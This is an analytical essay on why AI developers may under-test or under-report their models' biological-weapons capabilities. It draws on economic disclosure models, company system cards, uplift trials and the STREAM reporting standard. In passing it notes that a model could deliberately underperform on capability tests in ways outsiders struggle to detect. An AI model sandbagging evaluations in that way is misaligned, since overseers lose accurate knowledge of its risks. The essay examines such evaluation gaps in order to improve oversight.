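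Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, allowed for costly investigation and also found that sellers investigate more when they can keep the results to themselves, but he thought they investigated too much. A seller who can hide bad news and advertise good news may pay for a test mainly to get a higher price, which moves money from buyer to seller without making anything more valuable. Shavell therefore concluded that requiring sellers to disclose is good for society. His paper supports the claim that a duty to disclose reduces testing, but not that society should do without the duty.

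Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) point out in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* that Shavell's conclusion assumes buyer and seller are equally ignorant before the investigation. They assume, more realistically, that the seller may already suspect a problem. In their example, a homeowner of ten years suspects that groundwater threatens the foundations. She could hire a surveyor, and if he found water, someone could repair the damage and prevent more. But if she must show his report to buyers, she may prefer not to hire him, so that buyers will assume her house is average.

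A developer is usually in the same position as this owner. Before it pays for an expensive biology study, it already has its previous models' scores, the results of cheap automated tests on the new model, and the impressions of staff who have used it. Developers who most strongly suspect that their model is dangerous therefore have the most to gain from not confirming it.

Bar-Gill and Porat nevertheless found in their basic analysis that requiring sellers to disclose works better than letting them choose. Voluntary disclosure can work better under further conditions, such as when sellers can invest in the asset before the sale. This condition matters for AI because developers, not customers, add the safeguards. A developer that privately learned of a danger could reduce it before release without telling anyone. The case for secrecy then depends on whether the developer would do so, which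 outsiders could not check.

The closest match to biology testing is a model of dangerous products. In Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, each firm can pay to learn how much harm its product will do on average, and testing costs some firms more than others. With a duty to disclose, the value of the information to a firm is

E(π(h)) − π(E(h)),

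where h is the harm, π(h) is the firm's profit when buyers expect that much harm, and E means the average over all possible levels of harm. In words, it is the average profit when buyers learn the truth minus the profit when they can only guess.

In an invented example, a firm earns 25 if buyers know its product is safe, 9 if they know it is harmful, and 16 if they think the two are equally likely. If firms must disclose test results, a firm that tests earns 17 on average, compared with 16 if it doesn't test, so it will pay up to 1 for a test. Without that duty, buyers suspect silent firms of hiding something, so suppose a silent firm earns only 12. A firm that tests then earns 25 after good news and 12 after bad news, an average of 18.5, compared with 12 if it doesn't test, so it will pay up to 6.5. More firms test, but those with bad results keep them secret. Polinsky and Shavell found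 that either regime can be better for society, depending on whether the benefit of the additional good news exceeds the harm from hiding the bad news.

In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the harm falls on the product's buyers, who buy less when they expect more harm. If the harm falls on strangers, a firm's earnings hardly depend on what customers believe about that harm, and the 25, 16 and 9 in the example become nearly equal. The test then has almost no market value under either regime. Firms in the model keep a modest commercial reason to test even when they must publish the results, but an AI developer may lack that reason from the start, unless officials, investors or its own staff give it another.

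Polinsky and Shavell note that the problem would disappear if regulators could fully control how firms gather information, because a duty to disclose could not then discourage testing. In practice, regulators know too little to do that. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of American bicycle makers, who must test whether their brakes will stop a 150-pound rider but need not test with a heavier rider or check how long the brake cables last. A rule that required one specific biology test could leave similar gaps.

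Sellers also have reasons to prefer uninformative tests. *Test Design*, a theoretical paper, finds that simple pass/fail certification is likely to dominate a market when sellers choose what information to provide, and that a planner could do better by setting a higher standard. A statement that a model is "below the threshold" is a pass/fail result, so it does not show whether the model came nowhere near the threshold or nearly crossed it.

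Regulators cannot assume that larger fines for concealment will produce more disclosure. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (Dye, 2017) models sellers who must pay damages if buyers catch them withholding an estimate of an asset's value. Sellers in the model disclose less often when the damages or the chance of getting caught increases. This result may not carry over to biology, because the damages in the model go to the buyers, whereas most victims of a pandemic would not be the developer's customers.

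### What rivals do to the calculation

The invented example assumed that safeguards cost 10 regardless of what other developers did. In a competitive market, the cost depends on whether blocked customers can go elsewhere. If every leading model has similar safeguards, a biologist gains little by switching, and the safeguards might cost a developer only 4. If a rival offers a comparable model without safeguards, they might cost 25. Under safeguards on proof, the private loss needed to make accurate testing worthwhile is the cost of safeguards plus 5, so it would be 9 in the first case and 30 in the second.

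OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to such a rival, as long as they stay more protective than the rival's. The clause rests on a reasonable point about marginal risk, the risk that one more release adds. An attacker who can already use an unguarded model gains little from a second one, so OpenAI's strictest safeguards would frustrate its users while preventing few attacks. But this holds only if the two models are equally useful to an attacker, which developers judge with the same imperfect tests. If a rival released a model without safeguards because its tests were too weak to reveal the danger, OpenAI could treat that release as grounds for weakening its own protection. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival limits the damage. If two developers both followed it, neither could weaken its safeguards below the other's, but a careless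 third developer could lead both to weaken theirs until they were only slightly more protective than its own.

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its original promise to pause, which had not depended on its position in the race. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe if the others carried on. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models and to influence the industry.

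This argument is hard to dismiss but also very convenient for a company that wants to keep selling. Any developer that is not clearly ahead can use it, and in a close race no developer may be clearly ahead. Since Anthropic will not commit to adopting its strictest recommendations unilaterally, its safeguards at the highest levels of risk depend partly on what rivals and governments do.

By softening their promises, OpenAI and Anthropic also strengthened their own incentive to test and to admit that a model is dangerous. A strict promise increases what a developer loses from an alarming result, which gives it a stronger reason not to find one. Suppose that an alarming result led to a pause costing 60 instead of safeguards costing 10. Accurate testing would then earn 74 on average, against 100 for skipping the test, and the developer's private loss would have to exceed 65 before testing became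 the better choice. The softer promises also reduce what outsiders can count on after a developer admits that a model is dangerous.

### Whether reputation, staff and liability already correct the incentive

A sceptic could accept this arithmetic but reply that L is large in practice, because AI companies depend on public trust, employ many people who worry about catastrophe, and could face ruinous lawsuits. These factors do raise L, but each deters some failures more than others.

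A seller's reputation reflects the quality of its product only if someone finds out what that quality is. Grossman noted that a seller has a reason to reveal poor quality only if some event after the sale leads to the seller being rewarded or punished for the true quality. For an unreliable car, that event is a breakdown, and breakdowns are common enough for buyers to learn which makers to avoid. A dangerous model, however, might be on sale for years without contributing to an attack, and its developer would look as responsible as one that had tested well.

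Outsiders can sometimes expose a weak test without waiting for a disaster, by testing the released model themselves. They may still find it hard to tell whether the weakness was an honest mistake or deliberate. Dranove and Jin describe this difficulty with certifiers, the firms that rate other firms' products. A certifier may build a reputation for accuracy and later exploit it. A reputation for leniency can also attract customers, so garages that inspect cars for emissions may pass a car that should fail. Customers who resent biology classifiers might likewise reward a developer for leniency.

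An alarming result can also be good publicity by showing how capable a model is, which gives a developer some reason to find danger or even exaggerate it. But a developer can promote a model's help with drug discovery without concluding that the model has crossed a weapons threshold, which is the only finding that triggers the safeguards.

Staff are probably a stronger check on underreporting than on under-testing. An employee who sees a worrying result disappear from a draft report can object, resign or tell a journalist, and managers know this. If the company never runs the study, there is no result to leak. The employee can complain only that managers rejected a proposed study, and managers can usually give a sensible reason for that. Staff who own shares also lose money if the company's products sell badly. Many may put safety first anyway, but they face some of the same pressure as their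 employer.

Liability would work best if developers had to pay for all the harm they caused. Polinsky and Shavell compared strict liability, under which a firm pays whether or not it was careful, with negligence, under which it pays only if it took too little care. Strict liability gives a firm a reason to learn about the risk and include it in the product's price. In their model, firms subject to negligence take enough care to avoid paying, so their incentives to test and disclose are essentially the same as with no liability.

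Neither form of liability would fully cover a pandemic, because the damage could exceed everything a developer owns and victims would struggle to trace the harm to the developer. The threat of a lawsuit may also discourage testing. If a developer finds a danger and releases the model anyway, its test results become strong evidence against it. A developer that never tested can say it did not know, although this defense is weaker where courts treat a failure to test as negligent in itself.

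Developers run far more tests than the simplest version of the calculation predicts, so reputation, staff and liability do seem to influence them. A developer would not test at all if it lost nothing from an incident and needed safeguards only when tests proved its model dangerous. Yet Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for expensive biology tests, and Anthropic gave Fable 5 new classifiers that its own verdict did not require. Developers already have some reason to test, which may be fear of an incident, the convictions of the people in charge or policies that lean toward safeguards by default. The remaining incentive to test less affects smaller choices, such as whether to pay for one more study or spend another month on elicitation. In those choices, the developer weighs a certain expense now against a harm that will probably never happen and would fall mostly on others if it did.

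## How a test can understate what a model can do

The verdict from a capability test depends on which version of the model the developer tests, how it handles refusals, which tools it supplies, how many attempts it counts, how much time experts get, which benchmark it picks and what score it treats as worrying. A developer can make each of these choices in a way that makes the model look less capable and still report every number accurately.

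### The version of the model

An attacker might steal a model's weights and train it further. A careful developer therefore tests both the model it will sell and a version that does not refuse, and also trains a version specifically for the dangerous task. But developers have ordinary reasons to do less testing than this. The finished model exists only shortly before launch, so testers often start with a checkpoint, a copy saved during training, and may never test abilities the model gained in the last weeks of training. Training a version for the dangerous task takes staff and computing power, and the company must then guard a model it has made more dangerous.

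As it had for Mythos 5, Anthropic took several of Mythos 5.1's scores from a copy saved earlier in training, without the usual training to refuse. It ran the automated tests for novel weapons on the final version. In the summary of its model report, Anthropic wrote that it ran all these evaluations on the final version, which is inconsistent with the report's detailed description. Anthropic considered the earlier copy representative but suspected that it might show some faults more strongly, such as overoptimistic plans and guesses presented as real figures. Such poor calibration was one reason Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Some of the reassuring evidence may therefore be a result of testing the earlier copy, although Anthropic saw some of the same faults in the final version.

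A bigger gap is the lack of tests on versions of a model trained for a specific dangerous task. A former OpenAI employee argued in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that developers underestimate the risk by leaving these versions untested. Only OpenAI had committed to testing them, he wrote, and public reports gave limited evidence that it was doing so. A commenter who had worked on early tests of this kind recalled warning colleagues in 2022 that the tests would be "worse than useless" without such training, and said they assured him they would add it eventually. Another reader objected that the most capable version of a model doesn't exist at launch, because customers go on to build better software around it. That is a good reason to retest after release, but developers should still test the specialised versions they could make beforehand.

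### Refusals

The simplest scoring rule counts a refusal as a wrong answer. Most benchmarks work this way, so a developer can adopt the rule without much thought. As the developer trains its models to refuse more, their scores can fall even while their underlying ability rises.

OpenAI corrects for refusals in its scoring. For each of its tests at the High threshold, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the report on its current flagship model, gives the ordinary score and a second score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

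| OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra | Ordinary score | Score with refusals counted as correct | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some questions with images | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, multiple choice | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

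Whether Astra passes the third test depends on the scoring rule. It falls well short of the 80% mark on the ordinary score and passes easily on the adjusted one. OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound, since the model might have got some of the refused questions wrong. But Astra could have passed without getting them all right. The test has 60 questions, so the two scores correspond to 38 and 54 correct answers, and Astra would have reached the mark by getting 10 of the 16 refused questions right.

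Vague or half-hearted answers are harder to catch than plain refusals. According to a passage thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic had another model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low helpfulness. A developer could also deliberately make a model score low, and outsiders would struggle to detect this from published results.

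### Tools and repeated attempts

A careful tester gives the model what a determined user would have, such as web search, a place to run code, plenty of time to think and software that keeps it working through a long task. Providing all this takes engineers' time, and a developer may prefer a simpler set-up because it makes results comparable with those of older models.

A test can understate a model's ability by a large margin. In June 2025 a critic of the developers' test reports pointed to a set of AI research tasks on which Anthropic had scored its model Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21. METR, an outside evaluator, had earlier scored the same model at 0.51. Anthropic scored its next model at 0.24, an improvement only a tenth as large as the difference between METR's score and its own for Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic had cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but the critic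 thought it should have explained why.

The number of attempts matters as much. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of completing a task each time it tries, and each attempt is independent of the others. Its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.1)^k.

A model that succeeds on 10% of single attempts has a 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If the developer's pass mark is 50%, the model scores 40 points below it when one attempt counts and about 15 points above it when ten do. The same critic noted a similar difference on Google DeepMind's one test of AI research ability, where DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 from single attempts, then recalculated it to allow for several and got about 0.72.

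Scoring a model on ten attempts per task is not always appropriate. A model with an average success rate of 10% may reliably solve one task in ten and never solve the other nine, in which case more attempts don't help. Repeated attempts also help an attacker only if he can recognise the successful one. A programmer can run ten versions of a program and keep the one that works, but a novice with ten laboratory plans may not know which is sound, and could lose weeks at the bench on each wrong choice. A developer can therefore defend counting single attempts in parts of biology, but the defence is weaker if the attacker has the training to sort good plans from bad, or the time and materials to try several.

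OpenAI does count repeated attempts when it tests Astra's resistance to misuse. If an attacker gets n tries, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help on any of them. The same reasoning applies to capability tests wherever an attacker could easily check the results. Testers usually don't apply it because of the cost, especially when people have to grade each answer.

### Expert time

Automated tests cannot replace specialists who spend days probing a model, following up on its mistakes and learning how to phrase questions. Anthropic's science fellows, who tried to design a harmful agent with Mythos 5.1's help, reported that they needed their own expertise to ask questions that drew out useful information. A tester with less knowledge or less time would have judged the same model less capable. Such experts are scarce, and a company can't easily hire many of them for the few weeks before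 a launch.

One person's opinion can dominate the results of a small panel. Two chemists gave Mythos 5.1 a 3 on Anthropic's scale of 0 to 4, meaning its help was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's. A third gave it 0. The median of the three ratings is 3 and the mean is 2. A developer that had hired only the third chemist would have reported that its model was no more helpful than a textbook.

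In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its testers' time from months to days. According to Jikguard's *OpenAI used to test its AI models for months* (2025), the newspaper had spoken to eight employees and outside testers. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, and found concerning capabilities only after two months. For o3, which OpenAI was about to launch, they had less than a week. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* also describes complaints that testers were working on checkpoints instead of the final models, and that OpenAI had specially trained only older, less capable models for its misuse tests.

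Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are". OpenAI also argued that automation had made testing more efficient, that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and that no common standard required special training. The point about automation is partly fair, since automated tests can run in days and by 2025 testers had biology benchmarks that did not exist when they examined GPT-4. But automation does not help a specialist who needs weeks to learn what a model can do. If the sources were right about GPT-4, a one-week test would have missed the capabilities that worried them.

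The sources were anonymous, and neither article gives an example of a biological capability that the shorter tests missed. So although the reporting is good evidence that testing time was reduced, it is only weak evidence that the tests reached a wrong conclusion. Time was still short in September 2026 for at least one outside evaluator, the UK AI Security Institute. The government body examined whether overseers could follow Astra's reasoning, and noted that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis.

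### Benchmarks

A good benchmark resembles the steps where a weapon-maker would get stuck, uses questions the model can't have memorised, and is hard enough that even the best models make mistakes. Developers often settle for less because public benchmarks are cheap and let readers compare companies. Specialists need months to write better ones, and the questions themselves may be hazardous.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) compared the three public benchmarks that developers used most. They thought the Virology Capabilities Test was by far the most informative, because it asks about practical know-how that people cannot look up. They were less impressed by ProtocolQA, which asks models to find errors inserted into published laboratory procedures. A real attacker could read the correct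 version. OpenAI uses a harder, open-ended form of ProtocolQA, and that version is the only test in the table above on which Astra missed the pass mark.

By June 2025 the best models had come close to the maximum score on nearly all public biology benchmarks except the virology test. Ho and Berg concluded from this that a low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score is ambiguous because benchmarks leave out so much of real laboratory work. A developer can therefore reasonably take reassurance from a low score and respond to a high one by pointing out that answering questions is different from working in a laboratory. But if the developer raises that objection only after seeing the score, no result could have changed its mind.

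Companies also have to decide when to drop a benchmark. OpenAI is considering retiring two of the three High tests that Astra passed, because it thinks they may have become too easy to distinguish between models. Anthropic plans to drop a test of whether a model can design DNA that suppliers' safety screening would miss, because it doubts that a good score means the DNA would work. These are sound reasons, but a developer that retires the tests its models pass also has fewer alarming results to explain. OpenAI handled this well for its Critical threshold by replacing two old tests with three new ones and publishing the old results a final time. No score in the new set of four exceeded its mark, although OpenAI expects to change the methods and marks as it learns more.

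### Pass marks

Two companies can disagree about whether the same benchmark score is worrying. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic considers a result notable if it matches the average expert, who scored 22.1%. OpenAI uses 31%, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. A score of 27% would therefore be notable to Anthropic but not to OpenAI. Current models score far above both thresholds, so the difference no longer changes the conclusion, but it could have a few years ago.

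A pass mark can also be stricter than a single percentage suggests. To reach even the lower of two levels of concern in Anthropic's DNA-screening test, a model must satisfy five criteria for all ten pathogens. A model with a 90% chance of satisfying them for each pathogen, independently of the rest, would reach the mark in only about 35% of runs through the ten, since 0.9^10 is about 0.35. The arithmetic is the same as in the example of repeated attempts, but here it favours the developer. Mythos 5.1 fell far short of the mark, satisfying all five criteria for only one pathogen.

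Ho and Berg found a stranger case in Anthropic's May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4. In one trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Anthropic set the threshold for significant additional risk at five times the score of people with only the internet. That score was 25%, so the threshold appeared to be 125%. This could make sense if scores could exceed 100%, but Anthropic had not published the range.

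A developer can have good reasons for setting a high threshold for safeguards. If tests exaggerate how useful a model is in practice, a low threshold would trigger safeguards for models that pose little danger. The best way to prevent abuse of the threshold is for the developer to set it before testing and explain what it represents. Otherwise, the developer can choose it after seeing how its model performed.

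### The 2025 criticisms and the 2026 reports

Ho and Berg reviewed eight developers. Anthropic had described ten biological-risk tests for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI had described four for o3 and the smaller o4-mini. Google DeepMind and Meta had done less. Ho and Berg found no published information about such tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Developers usually described the remaining tests in so little detail that readers had to take the results on trust. They left out even facts that were harmless to publish, such as how hard they had tried to elicit a model's full ability. Ho and Berg mentioned developers' incentive to find less risk as one reason to trust outside evaluators more.

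The critic who had compared Anthropic's scores with METR's also argued that developers reported strong results and then declared the capability absent without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. In 2025, OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices, although o3 had matched or beaten experts on most of the company's biology tests. Google DeepMind published results from six multiple-choice tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro without human scores for comparison. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it called one benchmark too easy to rule out danger. A few months later, it reported that newer models scored below its threshold on that benchmark but did not repeat the warning.

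These criticisms concern the quality of the evidence and do not prove that any of the models was dangerous. Ho and Berg concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that a language model could enable an amateur to build a weapon. They also thought the tests could not rule this out, and that Anthropic was therefore largely justified in applying stronger safeguards to Opus 4.

The 2026 reports from OpenAI and Anthropic address several of the complaints. OpenAI gives an expert baseline for each of its four High tests and shows how refusals affect the score. Anthropic publishes its grading scale and its marks for the automated tests, and explains which tests used the copy that did not refuse. It also discloses that updating its version of the virology test moved Opus 5's score from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5's from 0.56 to 0.59, reversing their order.

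Both companies now treat the lower of their two thresholds as crossed, so the problem arises mainly at the higher thresholds, where the tests are newer and the verdicts depend more on judgement. Some gaps in elicitation also remain. OpenAI tried various prompts and software set-ups on Astra, but says that further training and longer runs, among other things, might reveal more capability.

Developers still judge some models mainly by comparing them with earlier ones. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, from August 2025, describes a rule that required comprehensive tests only if a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo them. A model met that standard if it had at least four times the effective computing power or six months' worth of accumulated improvements in training and elicitation. In May 2026, Anthropic based its overall conclusion about Claude Opus 4.8 on the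 finding that it did not advance beyond the company's most capable model. This approach avoids repeating expensive tests, and it is safe if the comparison is reliable. But if a developer compares the models on benchmarks where both score near the top, it may not notice that the new one is better.

### Why biology is harder to test than computer security

In computer security, a tester can let a model try the dangerous task inside an isolated system, and a computer can check quickly and cheaply whether each attempt worked. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports how often the model turned known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100% on one set and 42.4% on another, up from 78.5% and 30.3% for the previous model. An outsider who gets a model to find a serious flaw in real software has also shown that a reassuring official score was wrong.

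Testers can't responsibly check a biological capability by making the weapon, so they have to use stand-ins, such as written questions, plans that experts grade or laboratory work with harmless materials, and then argue about how well these predict the real thing. Laboratory work is also slow and expensive. A computer can grade some designs, but it may accept a design that would fail in reality or reject one that would work, as Anthropic's doubts about its DNA test illustrate.

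Sceptics of the risk argue that the missing parts, manual skill and a well-equipped laboratory, are the hard ones. People learn the manual skill needed to make a virus by doing, and a laboratory is expensive and difficult to assemble unnoticed. Ho and Berg took both objections seriously but thought sceptics might overstate them, since many people already have access to laboratories and virologists do not treat manual skill as more important than other obstacles. They thought even a laboratory trial might exaggerate the benefit of AI by supplying equipment that an attacker would have to find, or understate it by ending long before a determined attacker would give up.

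### Two trials that point in different directions

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a real laboratory. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models had no safety classifiers. Participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together imitated building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the staff who judged their samples did not know who had used AI.

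The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2%), as did five in the internet group, which had no AI (6.6%). With so few successes, this comparison is weak evidence about whether AI helped. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. They calculated that, at the internet group's actual rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

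The more detailed results leaned towards the AI group. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. In an analysis they had not planned, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

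The trial measured what these novices could get out of the models, which was less than the models could offer. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. The models also frequently suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials in the task that required them. Hong and colleagues warned that their result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, since newer models, better software and more practised users could all change it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded, helped fund the trial, but the funders had no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure before the trial began.

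*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested models of the same generation on computer-based work and found a much larger effect. Ten people without science backgrounds answered questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47 people with technical training and programming experience typically did one coding task each, either with AI or with only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

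Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. That figure is a ratio of odds. In plain terms, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times as many correct answers. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without, while experts using the internet scored 22.2%. (The novices' 27.7% happens to fall between Anthropic's pass mark for that test and OpenAI's.)

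The best models often did better alone than novices did with AI. On a molecular-biology test, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. A developer that relies on a human trial may therefore understate what its model can do, because some participants don't recognise a good answer. On one long virology task, novices scored slightly higher without AI (58.2%) than with it (53.4%). The researchers had given every participant the key scientific paper, which probably removed much of AI's advantage, and had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

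This study also has weaknesses. Only ten people answered the written questions, and everyone knew whether they were using AI. Most of those answering were paid by the hour and got no reward for good results. The researchers thought this would discourage cheating, but it may have given people without AI little reason to persist with a very hard question.

A developer that wanted lighter safeguards could cite Hong and colleagues and accurately report that AI brought no significant improvement in a real laboratory, while one that wanted to justify strict safeguards or advertise its model could cite the fourfold improvement in Zhang and colleagues. The two findings are compatible, because models from mid-2025 greatly improved novices' answers on a screen and probably gave them modest help in the laboratory, although the laboratory estimate is very uncertain. Neither trial tested the much more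 capable models of 2026.

The laboratory result is more tempting to misuse because it is closer to reality and its headline is more reassuring. OpenAI treats Astra as High in biology as a precaution, and has written that further laboratory trials "may ultimately change this conclusion". If those trials are as small as this one and novices succeed as rarely, they would miss a doubling of novices' odds of success almost two-thirds of the time. A developer could then relax its safeguards because the trial was too small to detect the danger.

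## What developers publish about their biology tests

Most people who want to know whether a model is dangerous have to rely on the developer's model report. Suppose a developer reports that its model scored 45% on a virology test and is therefore below the threshold. To check that claim, a reader would first need a sample question, to see whether the test covers the hard parts of making a weapon or only textbook recall. The reader would also need to know how testers elicited the answers and how well people do on the same questions. A score of 45% is poor if experts average 80% and alarming if they average 22%. The report would also need to give the pass mark and say whether the developer set it before seeing the score. Finally, the developer has to explain how the score led to its verdict and what score would have changed it.

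### The STREAM standard

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, published by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues in August 2025, turned needs like these into a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. The team, from organisations including METR, SecureBio and GovAI, consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard has 28 criteria in six groups.

| Group | Criteria | What the developer must report |
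|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | 3 | The capability and kind of attacker the test concerns; which scores would show that the capability is present or absent; a sample question and answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; who wrote and checked the answer key; then, for human graders, who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed, or, for an automated grader, which model it was, how it worked and whether anyone validated it |
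| Elicitation | 3 | The versions tested; the safeguards active during the test and any attempts to get past them; the prompts, tools and sampling methods |
| The model's results | 3 | Average or best scores; margins of error and number of runs; results under other test conditions |
| Comparison | 5 | Who the human participants were, how they scored and what time and resources they had; or, without a human baseline, why there is none and what replaces it |
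| Interpretation | 5 | The verdict and the evidence for it; what would have changed it; how much the model may soon improve; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any notable disagreements |

Each criterion has a minimum version worth half a point and a fuller version worth a whole point. For example, a developer earns half a point for stating whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks a capability. To earn the full point, it must also give the scores that would count as strong evidence, justify them, and disclose whether it chose them before or after running the test. A developer that chose them afterwards can still earn the full point if it says so.

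STREAM measures how well a developer describes its tests, not how good the tests are. A developer could earn full marks for a weak test if the description let readers see that it was weak. The information must also appear in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for expert scores that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

The first version of STREAM covers only benchmarks, although McCaslin and colleagues offer some preliminary guidance on uplift trials. This is a serious limitation at the higher thresholds. Anthropic relied heavily on a crop-defence exercise and expert testers' opinions in its verdict on Mythos 5, so a developer in its position could comply fully with STREAM and still disclose little about its main evidence.

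### Three reports from spring 2025

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the STREAM standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped to write the standard. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, then all three met to settle disagreements, occasionally by majority vote. They sent their judgements to the companies for comment before finalising them.

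Some of the 28 criteria are alternatives, so at most 23 can apply to one test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one of its tests, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. A report combining the best practice from all three developers would have at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, eight of them fully. No developer met the other seven. None gave a sample question, described its elicitation in full or specified what evidence would have changed its verdict.

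Omissions like these can change what a result appears to mean. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on SecureBio's virology test, so the newer model appeared no better. OpenAI had used an easier format in which each question has one correct answer. When SecureBio tested both models in its recommended format, which requires finding every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated its format, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommendation, so this was hardly concealment. But readers had no warning that the format might be too easy to show a difference.

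Google gave no human scores for its six tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Reed and colleagues added scores that other researchers had published. Gemini beat the experts on three of the tests, and its scores on the other three were plausibly within the margin of error. The virology comparison favored Gemini because the experts had taken the harder form of the test. Even so, adding the human scores turned Google's chart of steady progress from one Gemini model to the next into one that showed a model performing at roughly expert level.

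The reports predate STREAM, so the developers were not ignoring an agreed standard. Reed and colleagues chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their flagship models or had disclosed too little about biology for a useful comparison.

### Late and missing reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model report. In 2023 it had promised the White House to publish one for every major release more powerful than the current state of the art (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Those reports were to include tests for dangerous capabilities, as far as Google could responsibly disclose them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google also promised to explain what part outsiders played in its risk assessments. These promises were voluntary, and legal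 duties to publish came later.

Google told TechCrunch that it had not published a safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro because the release was "experimental", according to All Global News' *Gemini AI Release vs. Safety Reports*. Google published a short model card on 16 April. Its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) lists tests the company ran under its safety framework, but includes no biology results. The main safety limitations it lists are that the model refused too often and could sound preachy.

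By 9 May, Google had expanded the card to include its judgement that the model had not reached the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which is significant help to attackers with few resources. The model gave accurate and detailed technical information and might lower barriers at several stages, but it did not "consistently or completely" get an attacker through the main bottlenecks. Readers can't tell from this how consistent the help would have had to be to reach the threshold. Google reported only its internal tests, although outside testers had also examined the model. It published a longer report in late June, three months after releasing the model.

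In August, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust in an open letter published by the activist group PauseAI. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Google said it was meeting its commitments and that the UK AI Security Institute had been among the testers, which it had previously declined to confirm. Part of the dispute was about when a model counts as deployed. Gülen (2025) explains in *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* that Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage, but the lawmakers wanted reports as soon as the public could use a model. The lawmakers' definition makes more sense for biological risk, since an attacker can use a preview as easily as a finished product.

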